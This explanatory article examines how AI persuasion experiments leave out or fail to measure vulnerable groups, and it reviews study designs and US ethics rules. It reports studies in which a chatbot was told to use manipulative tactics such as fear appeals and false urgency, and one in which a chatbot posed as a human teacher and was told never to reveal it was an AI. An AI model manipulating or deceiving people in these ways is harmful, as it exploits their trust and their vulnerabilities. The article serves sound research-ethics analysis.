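# Exclusion of vulnerable populations from AI persuasion experiments

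## What is an AI persuasion experiment, and who counts as a vulnerable participant?

An AI persuasion experiment is a randomised study of whether an AI system can change people's minds. Some participants talk with a chatbot that argues for a position and others do not, and researchers compare how much each group's beliefs or behaviour changed. Universities, AI companies and government institutes run these experiments to learn how much influence chatbots could have over voters, donors, patients and investors. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models moved opinions further than champion debaters and professional canvassers did.

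Nearly all participants in AI persuasion experiments are consenting adults who answer surveys for pay. The experiments rarely include children, teenagers, people in a mental-health crisis, people with dementia or another cognitive impairment, or people who are socially isolated. Ethics committees consider many of these people vulnerable and restrict research on them. Chatbots might sway these people most easily, in which case the experiments would miss the largest effects. Testing this requires defining what the experiments measure and what "vulnerable" means.

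### One experiment from sign-up to debriefing

Researchers running a hypothetical study on whether cities should make buses free for everyone under 25 might advertise it on an online panel, a pool of registered adults who take studies for pay. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, used the panel Prolific, accepted only fluent English speakers aged 18 or over, and paid them about £12 an hour. A woman who clicks on the bus study reads a description of it and agrees to take part.

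She then rates her view of free buses from 0 (entirely against) to 100 (entirely in favour). The fine scale matters because many shifts are small. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of chatbots with concealed motives, used a 0–100 slider rather than a short list of answers because a slider picks up slight changes and makes people less likely to start at one end, with no room to move further in that direction.

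Next, a computer randomly assigns her to a treated group or a control group. With enough participants, the two groups are alike on average in age, politics, mood and everything else, so a later difference between them must come from what happened in the study.

If she is assigned to the treated group, she chats with a model instructed to argue for free buses. In Hackenburg and colleagues' opinion studies, such conversations took a median of 14 minutes and six exchanges. If she is assigned to the control group, she might chat with a model about gardening. Some researchers give the control group something to read instead. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) used information cards that participants flipped over. Everyone then marks the same scale a second time. Akbulut and colleagues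 also tested behaviour, for instance by asking whether participants would sign a petition or give up part of their bonus for a cause. Finally, the researchers debrief participants by explaining what had been hidden from them.

The persuasive effect is the average change in the treated group minus the average change in the control group:

**effect = (treated after − treated before) − (control after − control before)**

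Suppose the treated group moves from 50 to 58 and the control group from 50 to 52. The effect is 8 − 2 = 6 points.

The subtraction corrects for changes in ratings that occur even when nobody argues. People think a question over once they have been asked it, and those who gave an extreme answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time, which statisticians call regression to the mean. *Just the Facts* (2026), which studies how AI conversations weaken belief in conspiracy theories, has control participants chat about an irrelevant topic for this reason.

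Researchers often calculate the effect slightly differently. Hackenburg and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts each person's final rating from their first rating, the issue and their assigned group, and used the estimate for assigned group as the effect. Because people were assigned at random, both methods estimate the same quantity. They estimated that the AI persuaders in their first two studies had an effect of 13.9 points. Akbulut and colleagues instead report how much more likely people were to change their beliefs after the chat than after the cards, which also favoured one side. A persuasive set of cards would make the same chatbot look less effective, so the results of the two studies cannot be compared directly.

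An effect of 6 points is an average, so everyone may have moved by 6 points, or one person in ten may have moved by 60 and the rest not at all. To find out whether a group is more susceptible, meaning that the same conversation has a larger effect on its members, researchers have to repeat the calculation within that group. If anxious participants shift by 12 points after the persuasive chat but by 7 after the gardening chat, the effect on them is 5 points, which is below average despite their large shift. Researchers can't do this calculation for a group with no members in the sample.

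### Persuasion and manipulation

Those 6 points could come from good arguments or from tricks. The usual vocabulary for telling them apart comes from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024). The paper uses "persuasion" for any influence on a person's beliefs or actions that the person could, at least in theory, resist, which excludes coercion. The term covers both rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information in ways likely to damage a person's decision-making. Deception is a form of manipulation that plants false beliefs.

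El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to apply in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites solid evidence on the benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. Most real conversations mix the two kinds of influence.

The rating scale cannot distinguish manipulation from other persuasion either. Akbulut and colleagues counted eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and false urgency, in their model's replies about public policy. When the model was explicitly told to use these tactics, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one, compared with 8.8% when it was given only a goal. Yet on policy questions the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people they persuaded. A persuasive effect is therefore evidence that people changed their minds, but very weak evidence of how. This matters for the people the experiments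 exclude, because the main concern is that they will be manipulated. One example of harm from El-Sayed and colleagues is an AI system that convinces someone they have no friends, which leads the person to self-harm.

### What researchers owe the people they study

An ethics board normally has to approve an experiment on people before it begins. In the US, this board is called an institutional review board, or IRB. The main US rules are called the Common Rule. According to the *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), a board needs at least five members, including one whose main concerns are outside science and one with no other tie to the institution. The board can approve a study, require changes or reject it.

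The board's first concern is informed consent, which means that a participant agrees to take part after learning the study's purpose, length and risks, and knows that she may stop at any time without penalty. Valid consent requires capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate such a decision. For children, a parent usually gives permission and the child gives assent, which is the child's own agreement. Under *§ 46.402 Definitions* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, merely failing to object does not count as assent. The section defines children as people below the legal age for consenting to the procedures in question, regardless of how much a particular child understands.

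Review boards most often use the standard of minimal risk, which means that the likelihood and severity of harm are no greater than those of daily life or a routine examination. A 15-minute conversation about bus fares easily meets this standard. A conversation about whether therapy is worthwhile might meet it for most adults but not for someone who is thinking of suicide.

Persuasion researchers often conceal something from participants, because a participant who knows that a chatbot is meant to change her mind may resist it. Ethicists call this deception. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Akbulut and colleagues told some participants that they were trying out a new investment platform, and invented the funds.

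Debriefing is meant to repair the damage. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz. Costello and colleagues went further in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), where the model had argued for conspiracy theories. Participants first read that the AI might have used false information. They then talked to a fresh copy of a model that had the earlier transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim, and rated their belief a third time. Such debriefing depends on participants being able to take in the correction and staying to the end, so a person who closes the window in distress halfway through doesn't receive it.

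### Vulnerable by category or by situation

A vulnerable participant is someone at greater risk than others of being harmed or wronged by taking part in research. *Vulnerability in Research* (Gordon, 2020), a guide for ethics boards, describes two ways to recognise such a person, the categorical and the contextual.

The categorical account treats certain groups as vulnerable and holds that everyone in them needs extra protection. The Common Rule lists children, prisoners, people with impaired decision-making capacity, and economically or educationally disadvantaged people. Such a list is easy to apply, and it fits children fairly well because they are all vulnerable for the same reason, which is that they are still developing the capacity to decide for themselves. It is crude for other groups. Gordon points out that "economic disadvantage" covers both a student who has run out of beer money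 and a single mother who cannot feed her children.

On the contextual account, vulnerability depends on a person's situation, so it varies in degree and can come and go. Gordon's example is a wealthy chief executive who arrives at an emergency department with chest pain. He belongs to no protected group and still has all his mental abilities, but he temporarily cannot use them well, and a researcher seeking his consent could easily take advantage of him. A mental-health crisis clearly makes someone vulnerable, and so does isolation, though that may last for years.

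International guidance has moved from listing vulnerable groups towards describing situations that make people vulnerable. *Chasing ‘vulnerability’ across six decades of the Declaration of Helsinki* (Lindholm, Karjalainen and Launis, 2025) traces this change through successive versions of the World Medical Association's code for medical research. The 2000 version listed five vulnerable groups, and the 2013 version listed none. The 2024 version refers to people in a situation of greater vulnerability, for reasons that may be fixed or may change, and requires researchers to weigh the harm of excluding them against the harm of including them. Critics had argued that blanket exclusion stereotyped whole groups and left them with few treatments tested on people like them.

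Laws still list vulnerable groups, but the lists differ. In *Vulnerability in research ethics*, Findley, Ghosn and Lowe (2024) counted 68 distinct categories of vulnerable people in the rules on social and behavioural research in 107 countries. They prefer to ask whether a vulnerability is inherent in the person, arises from the situation, or comes from the research itself. The last possibility matters for persuasion studies because a researcher can harm a participant by leaving her with a false belief about her health.

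The choice between the accounts affects how researchers can screen participants in an online experiment. They can use a tick-box to exclude people under 18, but no such box exists for someone whose marriage ended the day before. Findley and colleagues cite a US estimate that 22.8% of adults had some mental illness in 2021, and they report that many survey researchers nevertheless consider vulnerability irrelevant to their work. Ordinary samples of adults must include many vulnerable people whom nobody has identified.

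For temporary conditions, Gordon suggests postponing enrolment until the person has recovered. This is a sensible way to protect the chief executive, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to know how a chatbot affects people during a crisis.

### Capacity, susceptibility and exposure

Discussions of "vulnerable people and AI persuasion" tend to conflate three properties: being unable to consent, being easily persuaded, and spending a lot of time with chatbots. These may well overlap in real populations, but none implies another by definition, as three invented people illustrate.

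- A 16-year-old on her school's debating team has argued both sides of free bus travel and does not budge after the chat. Where the age of consent to research is 18, she still cannot enrol on her own signature.
- An accountant of 45 understands every line of the consent form. He has never given buses a thought, and he moves 30 points in a quarter of an hour.
- A night-shift worker talks for two hours a day to a companion chatbot, a system that people use as a friend or confidant. She has full capacity and takes its opinions no more seriously than a horoscope.

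Protections mostly depend on a person's capacity to make a valid decision about taking part and on how open they are to pressure while making it. The rules give little weight to how far a chatbot would then persuade them. Gordon advises boards to ask whether a study of less vulnerable people could answer the same scientific question. A study of ordinary adults could show whether AI can persuade people at all, so a board has good reason to insist on them for that question. But a study of whether AI persuades 14-year-olds more than it persuades their parents has to include 14-year-olds.

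The concern that excluding vulnerable people leaves a blind spot rests equally on their susceptibility to persuasion and their exposure to it, and has little to do with consent. These experiments can measure a group's susceptibility if its members are in the sample. The standard design cannot capture exposure for anyone, because it gives each treated participant roughly the same amount of persuasive content, regardless of how much they encounter in daily life. This is a serious omission because, as Hackenburg and colleagues note, the amount of persuasive content that reaches people varies far more than the content's power, so exposure can matter more for mass persuasion. A group that moves 3 points per conversation and has one every night could shift more overall than a group that moves 12 points and has one a year.

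Repeated conversations could also have little lasting effect. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants five to ten months later, the average effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. They leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect, so multiplying the effect of one chat by the number of chats is guesswork, for vulnerable people and everyone else.

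## Who is missing from AI persuasion experiments, and at which step do they drop out?

AI persuasion experiments exclude children by admitting only adults. Other vulnerable groups are usually missing without any rule that excludes them by name. The recruitment methods for four of the largest experiments mention no health screening, so adults with depression, severe loneliness or early dementia could in principle have taken part, and some almost certainly did. Others never heard of the study, failed a test at the start or quit partway through, and the published methods seldom show how many.

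### Four large experiments compared

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how far 19 models could shift British adults' views on 707 political issues. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues) had chatbots argue for candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and for or against legalising psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with campaign advertisements on immigration and the minimum wage. The table lists these studies alongside the Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues.

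| | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Lin and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Akbulut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 76,977 (42,357 different people) | 2,306 in the US, 1,530 in Canada, 2,118 in Poland, 501 on the drugs measure | 19,145 in two studies | 10,101 in the UK, US and India |
| Source | Prolific | Prolific and CloudResearch Connect (US election study) | Prolific | Crowd-working platforms, not named |
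| Minimum age | 18, stated | 18 in the US election study, by panel rule | 18, by panel rule | Not stated |
| Health screening | None described | None in the recruitment notes | None described | None described |
| Checks | Writing test before entry | Low-quality data excluded in a robustness check | None described | Quiz on the investment task; quiz after debriefing |
| Lost along the way | 1.7–3.5% | 6% in the US, 10% in Canada, 11% in Poland | 0.3–2.0% (first study) | Not reported |
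| On vulnerable groups | No statement in the article | No statement in the recruitment notes | Their manipulation named as a risk | Left to future work |

The studies can't be ranked by their dropout figures because the figures have different starting points. Hackenburg and colleagues counted people who left after the computer assigned them to a group. Lin and colleagues counted from the end of the opening questions in the US and Canada, but from the start in Poland. The figures for Chen and colleagues measure missing final answers.

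A study with "none described" may still have excluded people, because a researcher can set a panel's filters to leave out certain people without mentioning it in the paper.

Prolific and CloudResearch Connect register only adults, so researchers who recruit through them exclude minors whether or not they intend to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* used Prolific and so had the same limit. There are legal reasons for the limit, mainly the rules on parental permission.

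Chen and colleagues come closest to stating the problem. They conclude that AI persuasion becomes dangerous under particular conditions, including foreign interference, mass misinformation and the manipulation of vulnerable populations. But the background data they report cover only age, sex, race, ideology, party, voting and opinions on six policies. Without data on health or isolation, their results can't show whether the risk to vulnerable populations is real.

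### The Google DeepMind study

Akbulut and colleagues set out to measure harmful manipulation, while the other studies measured persuasion in general. Their paper gives the methods behind the manipulation results in Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, the document that describes the model's abilities and risks. Part of Google's published safety evidence therefore leaves out anyone missing from their sample.

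The team ran nine experiments, one each on public policy, finance and health in the UK (3,590 people), the US (3,749) and India (2,762). An internal Google DeepMind ethics board, chaired by independent academics, supervised the work. Participants in the policy experiments considered one of three national issues, such as high-speed rail in the UK or farm subsidies in India. Those in the finance experiments divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. Those in the health experiments chose between two invented supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation, the stronger of which had a greater risk of side effects.

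About a third of participants turned over six information cards, and the rest exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini 3 Pro. In the "explicit steering" version, the researchers ordered the model to use manipulative tactics. In the "non-explicit steering" version, they gave it only a persuasive goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

The researchers then grouped people by their initial ratings. People who initially disagreed with the chatbot counted as persuaded only if their rating crossed the midpoint of 50. Those who were neutral or already agreed with it counted only if they moved at least half of the remaining distance, for instance from 60 to 80. These rules make the results easy to count but discard much of the information about how far people moved. For example, a change from 10 to 45 doesn't count as persuasion, but a change from 49 to 51 does.

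The results are odds ratios, which divide the odds of an outcome after talking to the chatbot by the odds after reading the cards. The odds are the number of people who showed the outcome divided by the number who did not. A ratio of 1 means that the chatbot did no better than the cards. On finance, 316 people strengthened their initial preference after talking to the explicitly steered model and 328 did not, so the odds were 0.96. After the cards, 99 did and 489 did not, so the odds were 0.20. The odds ratio is therefore 4.76, but the share of people who strengthened their preference was only about three times as high with the model, at 49% compared with 17%.

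| Odds ratio against the cards (explicit / non-explicit steering) | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened an existing view | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Switched sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Signed a petition or asked for advice | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Gave up or staked money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

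The chatbot was most effective on finance, where it changed both people's beliefs and how they used a real bonus. On policy, it changed beliefs and won petition signatures, but the rise in donations was not statistically significant. On health, only the explicitly steered model beat the cards, and only at getting people to switch sides. The other version was significantly worse than the cards at strengthening views.

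The health column offers little reassurance about sick people. Akbulut and colleagues give two explanations for it, neither of which concerns how a chronically ill person would respond. The model's safety training may have made it stiff on medical subjects, and participants did rate it as more repetitive and less helpful there. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group. Participants picked the complaint most relevant to them, so some may well have had poor sleep or stomach trouble, but the health questionnaire at the end asked how much they thought about their health and whether they tried to make healthy choices, not whether they were ill.

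Conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt were associated with less change in belief and behaviour, while attempts to malign another group or sow doubt about people's sources of information were associated with more change in belief. These correlations were not corrected for the number of tests, and the model may have appealed to fear when it was already failing to persuade. The participants were also adults from crowd-working platforms, so the results can't show whether a frightening message also fails with someone who is already very anxious.

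#### Differences between countries

Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other in only 5 of 12. On policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to act or to part with money, but less likely to strengthen their views. The researchers conclude that findings from one country may not apply to another.

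That is a sensible warning, but these comparisons do not show that one country is more susceptible than another. The tests pool the conditions within each country, so they compare how often people changed their minds or acted, not how much more often they did so after the chatbot than after the cards. Indian participants may have been more willing to sign a petition regardless of who made the case for it. The policies, funds and bonuses also differed between countries. The comparisons do show that two groups of adults can respond very differently to much the same study, so nobody should assume without a test that teenagers or people with dementia would respond as the average adult does.

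#### The debriefing quiz

The debriefing had to tell participants that the charities, funds and supplements did not exist, and that the "market replay" that was supposed to decide what their investment earned was also made up.

The compulsory quiz at the end is a better safeguard than a page of text that people can click past. But a man with memory loss might fail it repeatedly, or pass it and remember the next morning only that a supplement had greatly improved his sleep. Akbulut and colleagues do not report how many people failed the quiz or what happened to them.

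#### What the study left for later

The researchers suggest future work on the use of highly personalised, subliminal techniques to exploit vulnerable populations. They separately list mental health, companionship and romance as settings that may need testing. They deliberately kept the stakes low because they consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, as the paper summarises it, prohibits AI practices that exploit people's vulnerabilities and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The study measured small, reversible changes in a general sample of panel workers. It is useful evidence that a model can influence people, but it left out the cases the prohibition was written for and so provides little evidence about them.

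### Before the study begins

Most people are excluded before any researcher is involved, because they never join a survey panel. To join, they have to hear about it, own a device, register, read instructions and want to answer surveys for a few pounds. A patient on a psychiatric ward is unlikely to do this, and so is a woman with moderate dementia whose daughter handles her email. This step may well exclude more vulnerable people than all later steps combined, but nobody can count the people who never signed up.

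The pool is also smaller than the reported participant counts. Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 participants, but these were only 42,357 different people, who took part almost twice on average. Regular panel members are used to reading instructions, rating statements and typing to strangers. Recruiting a university's own students, the usual alternative, doesn't help researchers reach the missing groups.

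The panel's age limit comes next, and it is the only one of these barriers that removes a whole group. A Prolific sample of any size contains no openly registered 14-year-olds, so this gap is easy to see. Studies lose only some ill and impaired adults, and a reader of the finished paper cannot tell whether the share lost was a tenth or nine-tenths.

Explicit health screening is rare in studies of political opinion and more common in studies where a chatbot offers emotional support. Researchers in the latter may exclude applicants who report suicidal thoughts or a severe mental illness. One way to screen for suicidal thoughts is the PHQ-9, a widely used depression questionnaire. Its last question is about thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm, and researchers can exclude anyone who answers anything but "not at all".

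A rule that excludes people with severe depression protects them, and readers can see who was left out. But if the study then finds that more depressed participants were no easier to influence, that finding covers only mild and moderate depression. A persuasion study that doesn't ask about health can include people in crisis without the researchers knowing.

Some researchers add their own entry test. Hackenburg and colleagues admitted only people who passed a short writing exercise. This is reasonable when the treatment is a typed conversation, because participants have to be able to write a few sentences. But it also excludes people who struggle to write because of a stroke, a learning disability or poor schooling, and some of them may use chatbots by voice every day.

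### During the study

Attention checks are questions that anyone who is reading properly should get right. Researchers use them because a participant who clicks at random has not really received the treatment and adds noise to the result. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 140 psychology students answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed some of them with a chatbot. Three of the 30 were very easy questions included as attention checks, such as how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry". The researchers excluded 14 students who got at least one of these wrong, two who answered suspiciously fast, and one who had looked things up.

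Attention checks excluded a tenth of a group of undergraduates with a mean age of about 22. There is no reason to think that these students had any impairment, and they were probably just bored. For other people, though, the same question can test memory and concentration, and researchers can't tell from a wrong answer alone whether the person was careless or cognitively impaired.

A rule that allows no mistakes also magnifies small differences in ability. Suppose that a healthy participant gets each check right 98% of the time and a person with mild cognitive impairment 80% of the time. The chance of passing all three is the single chance multiplied by itself three times:

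**healthy: 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.94**

**impaired: 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.51**

A study's checks could remove half of its impaired participants and almost none of its healthy ones, even if the impaired participants answered most of the checks correctly. These figures are invented, because a study that doesn't measure impairment can't report how many impaired people its checks removed.

Comprehension checks test more than attention. In the finance task, Akbulut and colleagues asked what a participant would earn if she left an extra £1 invested and the market returned 3%. The answer is £2, because she keeps a guaranteed £1, and the invested £1 doesn't change if the return is between −5% and 5%. A tired adult could get that wrong. The paper does not say whether participants who answered incorrectly could continue. If they could not, the topic on which the chatbot was most persuasive also had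 the hardest entry test.

The last people to drop out are those who start the experiment but don't finish it. Most analyses need a second rating, so participants who leave before giving one contribute little or nothing. The chat itself seems to drive some people away. In the first study by Chen and colleagues, final answers were missing for 0.25% of the people who watched an unrelated video or saw a blank page, and for between 1.4% and 2.0% of those assigned to a chatbot.

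These losses are small, which is reassuring about the average participant but much less so about a minority. In a study of 1,000 people, 50 of them severely depressed, losing 40% of the depressed participants and 2% of everyone else would mean losing 20 + 19 = 39 people. The overall dropout rate would be below 4%, even though two-fifths of the group that matters most here had left.

Hackenburg and colleagues used a standard check for whether dropout had distorted their results. They assumed that no one who left had changed their mind, filled in the missing ratings accordingly, and found that their main results held. Lin and colleagues did something similar for the 16% of American participants who did not return for a follow-up survey. These checks test whether the overall estimate holds up despite dropout, but they can't show how persuasion would have worked on a distressed person who left,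 because they assume that person's response.

People who leave early may also miss the debriefing. Before the American election chats, Lin and colleagues told participants that the AI was neutral, and told them only in the debriefing that it had been instructed to persuade them.

### Present but unmeasured

Unlike children, lonely and depressed adults can often take part in these experiments. Many own a computer, type well and can spare a quarter of an hour. Paid surveys can be done alone at home, so panels may even attract isolated people. At the national rate of 22.8% that Findley and colleagues cite, about 850 of the 3,749 Americans in the Google DeepMind study would have had a mental illness. The rate among panel members may be higher or lower than in the population, so the true number could be well above or below 850, but it is very unlikely to be near zero.

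The published averages already include answers from vulnerable people who took part, but nobody can pick those answers out because the researchers did not ask about loneliness, mood or memory. Hackenburg and colleagues collected age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, and how confident people were in their view and how much they cared about the issue. Lin and colleagues describe questions on politics, trust in AI, demographics and belief in God. Akbulut and colleagues measured familiarity with AI and, for the finance task, attitudes to risk and knowledge of interest rates.

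People often describe both of these gaps as "vulnerable people are excluded", but they need very different remedies. To learn about 14-year-olds, researchers need new permissions, new recruitment and probably new topics. They could learn about lonely adults by adding a short questionnaire before the chat and comparing the persuasive effect at different levels of loneliness. This would take little effort, and leaving it out of a study with tens of thousands of participants is hard to justify.

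However, the lonely or depressed adults in these samples are not a random selection of such adults, because they felt well enough to log in, pass the checks and finish. Someone with recurrent depression may take surveys only in good months. By measuring the depression already in these samples, researchers would therefore learn much less about people in crisis than about people who are coping.

Size sets another limit. A comparison between the effect on one group and the effect on everybody else is always less precise than the overall average. If the group makes up a share *p* of the sample, and its ratings vary about as much as other people's, the margin of error grows by a factor of

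**1 / √(p × (1 − p))**

When a condition affects 22.8% of participants, the margin of error for the difference between people with and without it is about 2.4 times the margin for the average across all participants, which is manageable in a large study. When a condition affects 1% of participants, the margin is 10 times as large. Because precision improves only with the square root of the sample size, researchers would need about a hundred times as many participants to estimate the difference as precisely as the average. Even the biggest panel studies can't grow that much. To study rare and severe conditions, researchers would have to seek out people who have them, and an ethics board would have to decide whether to allow it.

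## Which ethics rules keep minors, people in crisis and people with impaired capacity out?

US rules do not ban AI persuasion experiments on minors, people in crisis or people with impaired capacity. They make adults who can consent for themselves much easier to study, because short, harmless studies of them can skip most of the review process. Researchers generally need parental permission to include children, and they need someone to consent on behalf of adults who lack capacity. English law is stricter about adults who lack capacity. None of these rules excludes people for being isolated or in crisis.

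### The exemption for brief, harmless studies

The US rules are in the eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, which is Part 46 of Title 45 of the federal regulations. The first subpart is the Common Rule, and later ones add protections for pregnant women, fetuses and newborns, for prisoners, and for children. Section 46.104 exempts several kinds of research from the Common Rule. The exemption that best fits a persuasion experiment is for "benign behavioral interventions", and it has four main conditions:

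- Participants are adults who agree beforehand to the task and to the collection of data.
- The task is brief, harmless, painless and not physically invasive. It is unlikely to have a significant adverse lasting impact, and the researcher has no reason to think that participants will find it offensive or embarrassing.
- Nobody can readily identify participants from the recorded data, or a leak of their answers would not damage them. Otherwise, a board has to check the privacy arrangements.
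- If the study deceives participants about its nature or purpose, they have agreed to take part after learning that they will be unaware of it or misled about it.

In 2017 an HHS advisory committee approved a guide to this exemption. In the guide, "brief" means a few minutes to a few hours, all on one day. That covers a single conversation with a chatbot but not a month with a companion chatbot. The committee gives the example of a study that plays music in nursing-home rooms every night for two weeks, which is harmless but too long. In another example, students use a simulated dating app on which a fake match rejects every one of them. The students agree in advance to some deception, but the study doesn't qualify because many of them would feel ashamed or humiliated. A study in which a chatbot tried to shame lonely people into changing their minds would probably fail to qualify for the same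 reason.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) did not need full review for the persuasion study in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They recruited adults through Prolific for two experiments. In the first, some participants talked with a chatbot that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. For half of these participants, the chatbot introduced itself as Nicole, a teacher in El Paso, and had instructions never to reveal that it was an AI.

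Yale's Human Subjects Committee deemed the research exempt. The paper does not name the exemption, but it was most likely the one for benign behavioural interventions. The main alternative covers research limited to surveys, interviews, tests or the observation of public behaviour, and trying to change someone's mind goes beyond that. If the committee used the behavioural exemption, at least the people who met Nicole should have agreed beforehand to being misled. The paper does not describe what they were told.

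The exemption's condition on lasting impact rules out only adverse effects. On a five-point scale, the chatbots moved support for immigrants' access to college benefits by 0.363 points immediately and by 0.206 points five weeks later, so more than half of the effect remained. Few people would consider that change of opinion harmful, but a lasting belief that antidepressants never work would be much harder to defend.

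Some persuasion studies go through ethics review and others do not. Hackenburg and colleagues obtained approval for their 2025 study of 19 models from committees at the Oxford Internet Institute and MIT and from a board at the UK AI Security Institute. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that it was not subject to board review because it only collected questionnaire data, without any intervention. The US definition of an intervention includes manipulating a person's environment for research purposes, so it would probably cover any study that shows people AI-written arguments to see whether the arguments change their minds.

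### The same study with 15-year-olds

If Chen and colleagues repeated their first experiment with 15-year-olds, using HHS money so that the full rules applied, they would lose the behavioural exemption because it covers only adults. Section 46.401 (eCFR) also bars using the exemption in research with children. HHS added that wording to the children's subpart in October 2024, through a rule (Federal Register, 2024) that aligned the older subparts with the revised Common Rule.

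The survey exemption wouldn't cover AI persuasion experiments on children either, because for children it applies only to educational tests and to observation of public behaviour in which the researchers take no part. The exemption for normal educational practices does apply to children, but using a chatbot to change pupils' views on immigration is not a normal educational practice.

The study would therefore need review. If it posed minimal risk and appeared on the government's list of eligible research, one experienced member of the review board could approve it, but only the full board could reject it.

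The reviewer would then have to place the study in one of four sections, depending on its risk and its benefit to the children.

| Section | When it applies | Main conditions | Parental permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.404 | No more than minimal risk | Adequate arrangements for the child's assent and parental permission | One parent can be enough |
| 46.405 | More than minimal risk, but a prospect of direct benefit to the child | The benefit justifies the risk, and the balance is at least as good as that of the alternatives | One parent can be enough |
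| 46.406 | More than minimal risk and no direct benefit, but likely knowledge about the child's disorder or condition | The risk is only slightly above minimal, the experience resembles what such children would go through anyway, and the knowledge is vitally important | Both parents |
| 46.407 | The study fits none of the other sections | It could help to understand, prevent or relieve a serious problem affecting children's health or welfare, and the HHS Secretary agrees after consulting experts and the public | Both parents |

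The tuition experiment probably falls under 46.404. Fifteen-year-olds hear arguments about immigration at school, at home and online, so a short chat adds little to the risks of daily life.

The classification depends on the topic. If the chatbot argued that skipping meals is a good way to lose weight, the risk would be more than minimal and the children would gain nothing. Section 46.406 would not cover healthy teenagers, because it requires the study to produce knowledge about a disorder or condition the participants have, so the study would need a decision by a member of the US cabinet under 46.407. A study of whether a chatbot could talk depressed teenagers out of treatment might qualify under 46.406, but only if a board accepted that the risk was barely above minimal. If the chatbot instead encouraged them to seek help, the study could qualify under 46.405, because they might benefit.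 Researchers can therefore test whether chatbots help teenagers more easily than whether they harm them.

#### Permission and assent

Where the rules require both parents' permission, one parent's is enough if the other is dead, unknown, legally incompetent or not reasonably available, or if only one has legal responsibility for the child. The child normally has to agree too, which is called assent. An ethics board considers children's age, maturity and psychological state when deciding whether they can assent, and a typical 15-year-old very likely can assent to a chat about tuition fees.

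A board can waive parental permission in two ways. The first is the general waiver of consent in section 46.116(f) of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021). The study must involve no more than minimal risk, must be impracticable without the waiver, and must not harm participants' rights or welfare. If it uses identifiable information, it must also be impracticable without that information in identifiable form. Where appropriate, participants or their representatives must receive further information afterwards. The time needed to collect parental forms does not by itself make a study impracticable, so a board could reasonably refuse a waiver for the tuition experiment.

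The second way covers studies where parental permission is not a reasonable means of protecting the child. The regulation's example is neglected or abused children. A board might also accept this reasoning for gay teenagers who confide in a chatbot because they are afraid to tell their parents. The researchers would need to provide another suitable protection and comply with federal, state and local law.

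#### Deception

An adult can agree to be misled, and the behavioural exemption depends on that agreement. When a child takes part, the parent must give permission and the child must assent, so the researchers have to decide how much to tell each of them. If they tell the parent that the chatbot will try to change the child's mind, the parent may tell the child. If they tell neither, both will have agreed to something other than what will happen.

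The regulation allows a board to approve a consent form that leaves out a study's true purpose, under the same conditions that allow it to waive consent. But the form must still include the information a reasonable person would want before deciding, and most parents would probably want to know that a chatbot would try to persuade their child about immigration. If the conditions are met, the board can avoid this conflict by waiving parental permission altogether, though parents would then learn less than they would have from a vague form.

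The researchers could at least drop the Nicole persona. Chen and colleagues found that, among adults, a chatbot posing as a teacher was no more or less persuasive than one that admitted to being an AI. The estimated difference was 0.00 points immediately and 0.018 points after five weeks, both well within the margin of error. Teenagers might respond differently, but the adult result gives an ethics board little reason to approve the disguise. It would be harder to stop hiding the chatbot's persuasive aim, because people who know about it may resist.

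### Adults with impaired capacity

#### The United States

The US regulation has no separate subpart for adults with impaired capacity. They appear only in the Common Rule's list of vulnerable groups. When a study is likely to include people from those groups, section 46.111(b) requires additional safeguards but does not specify any. An ethics board that regularly reviews research on one of these groups must consider adding a member who knows the group well.

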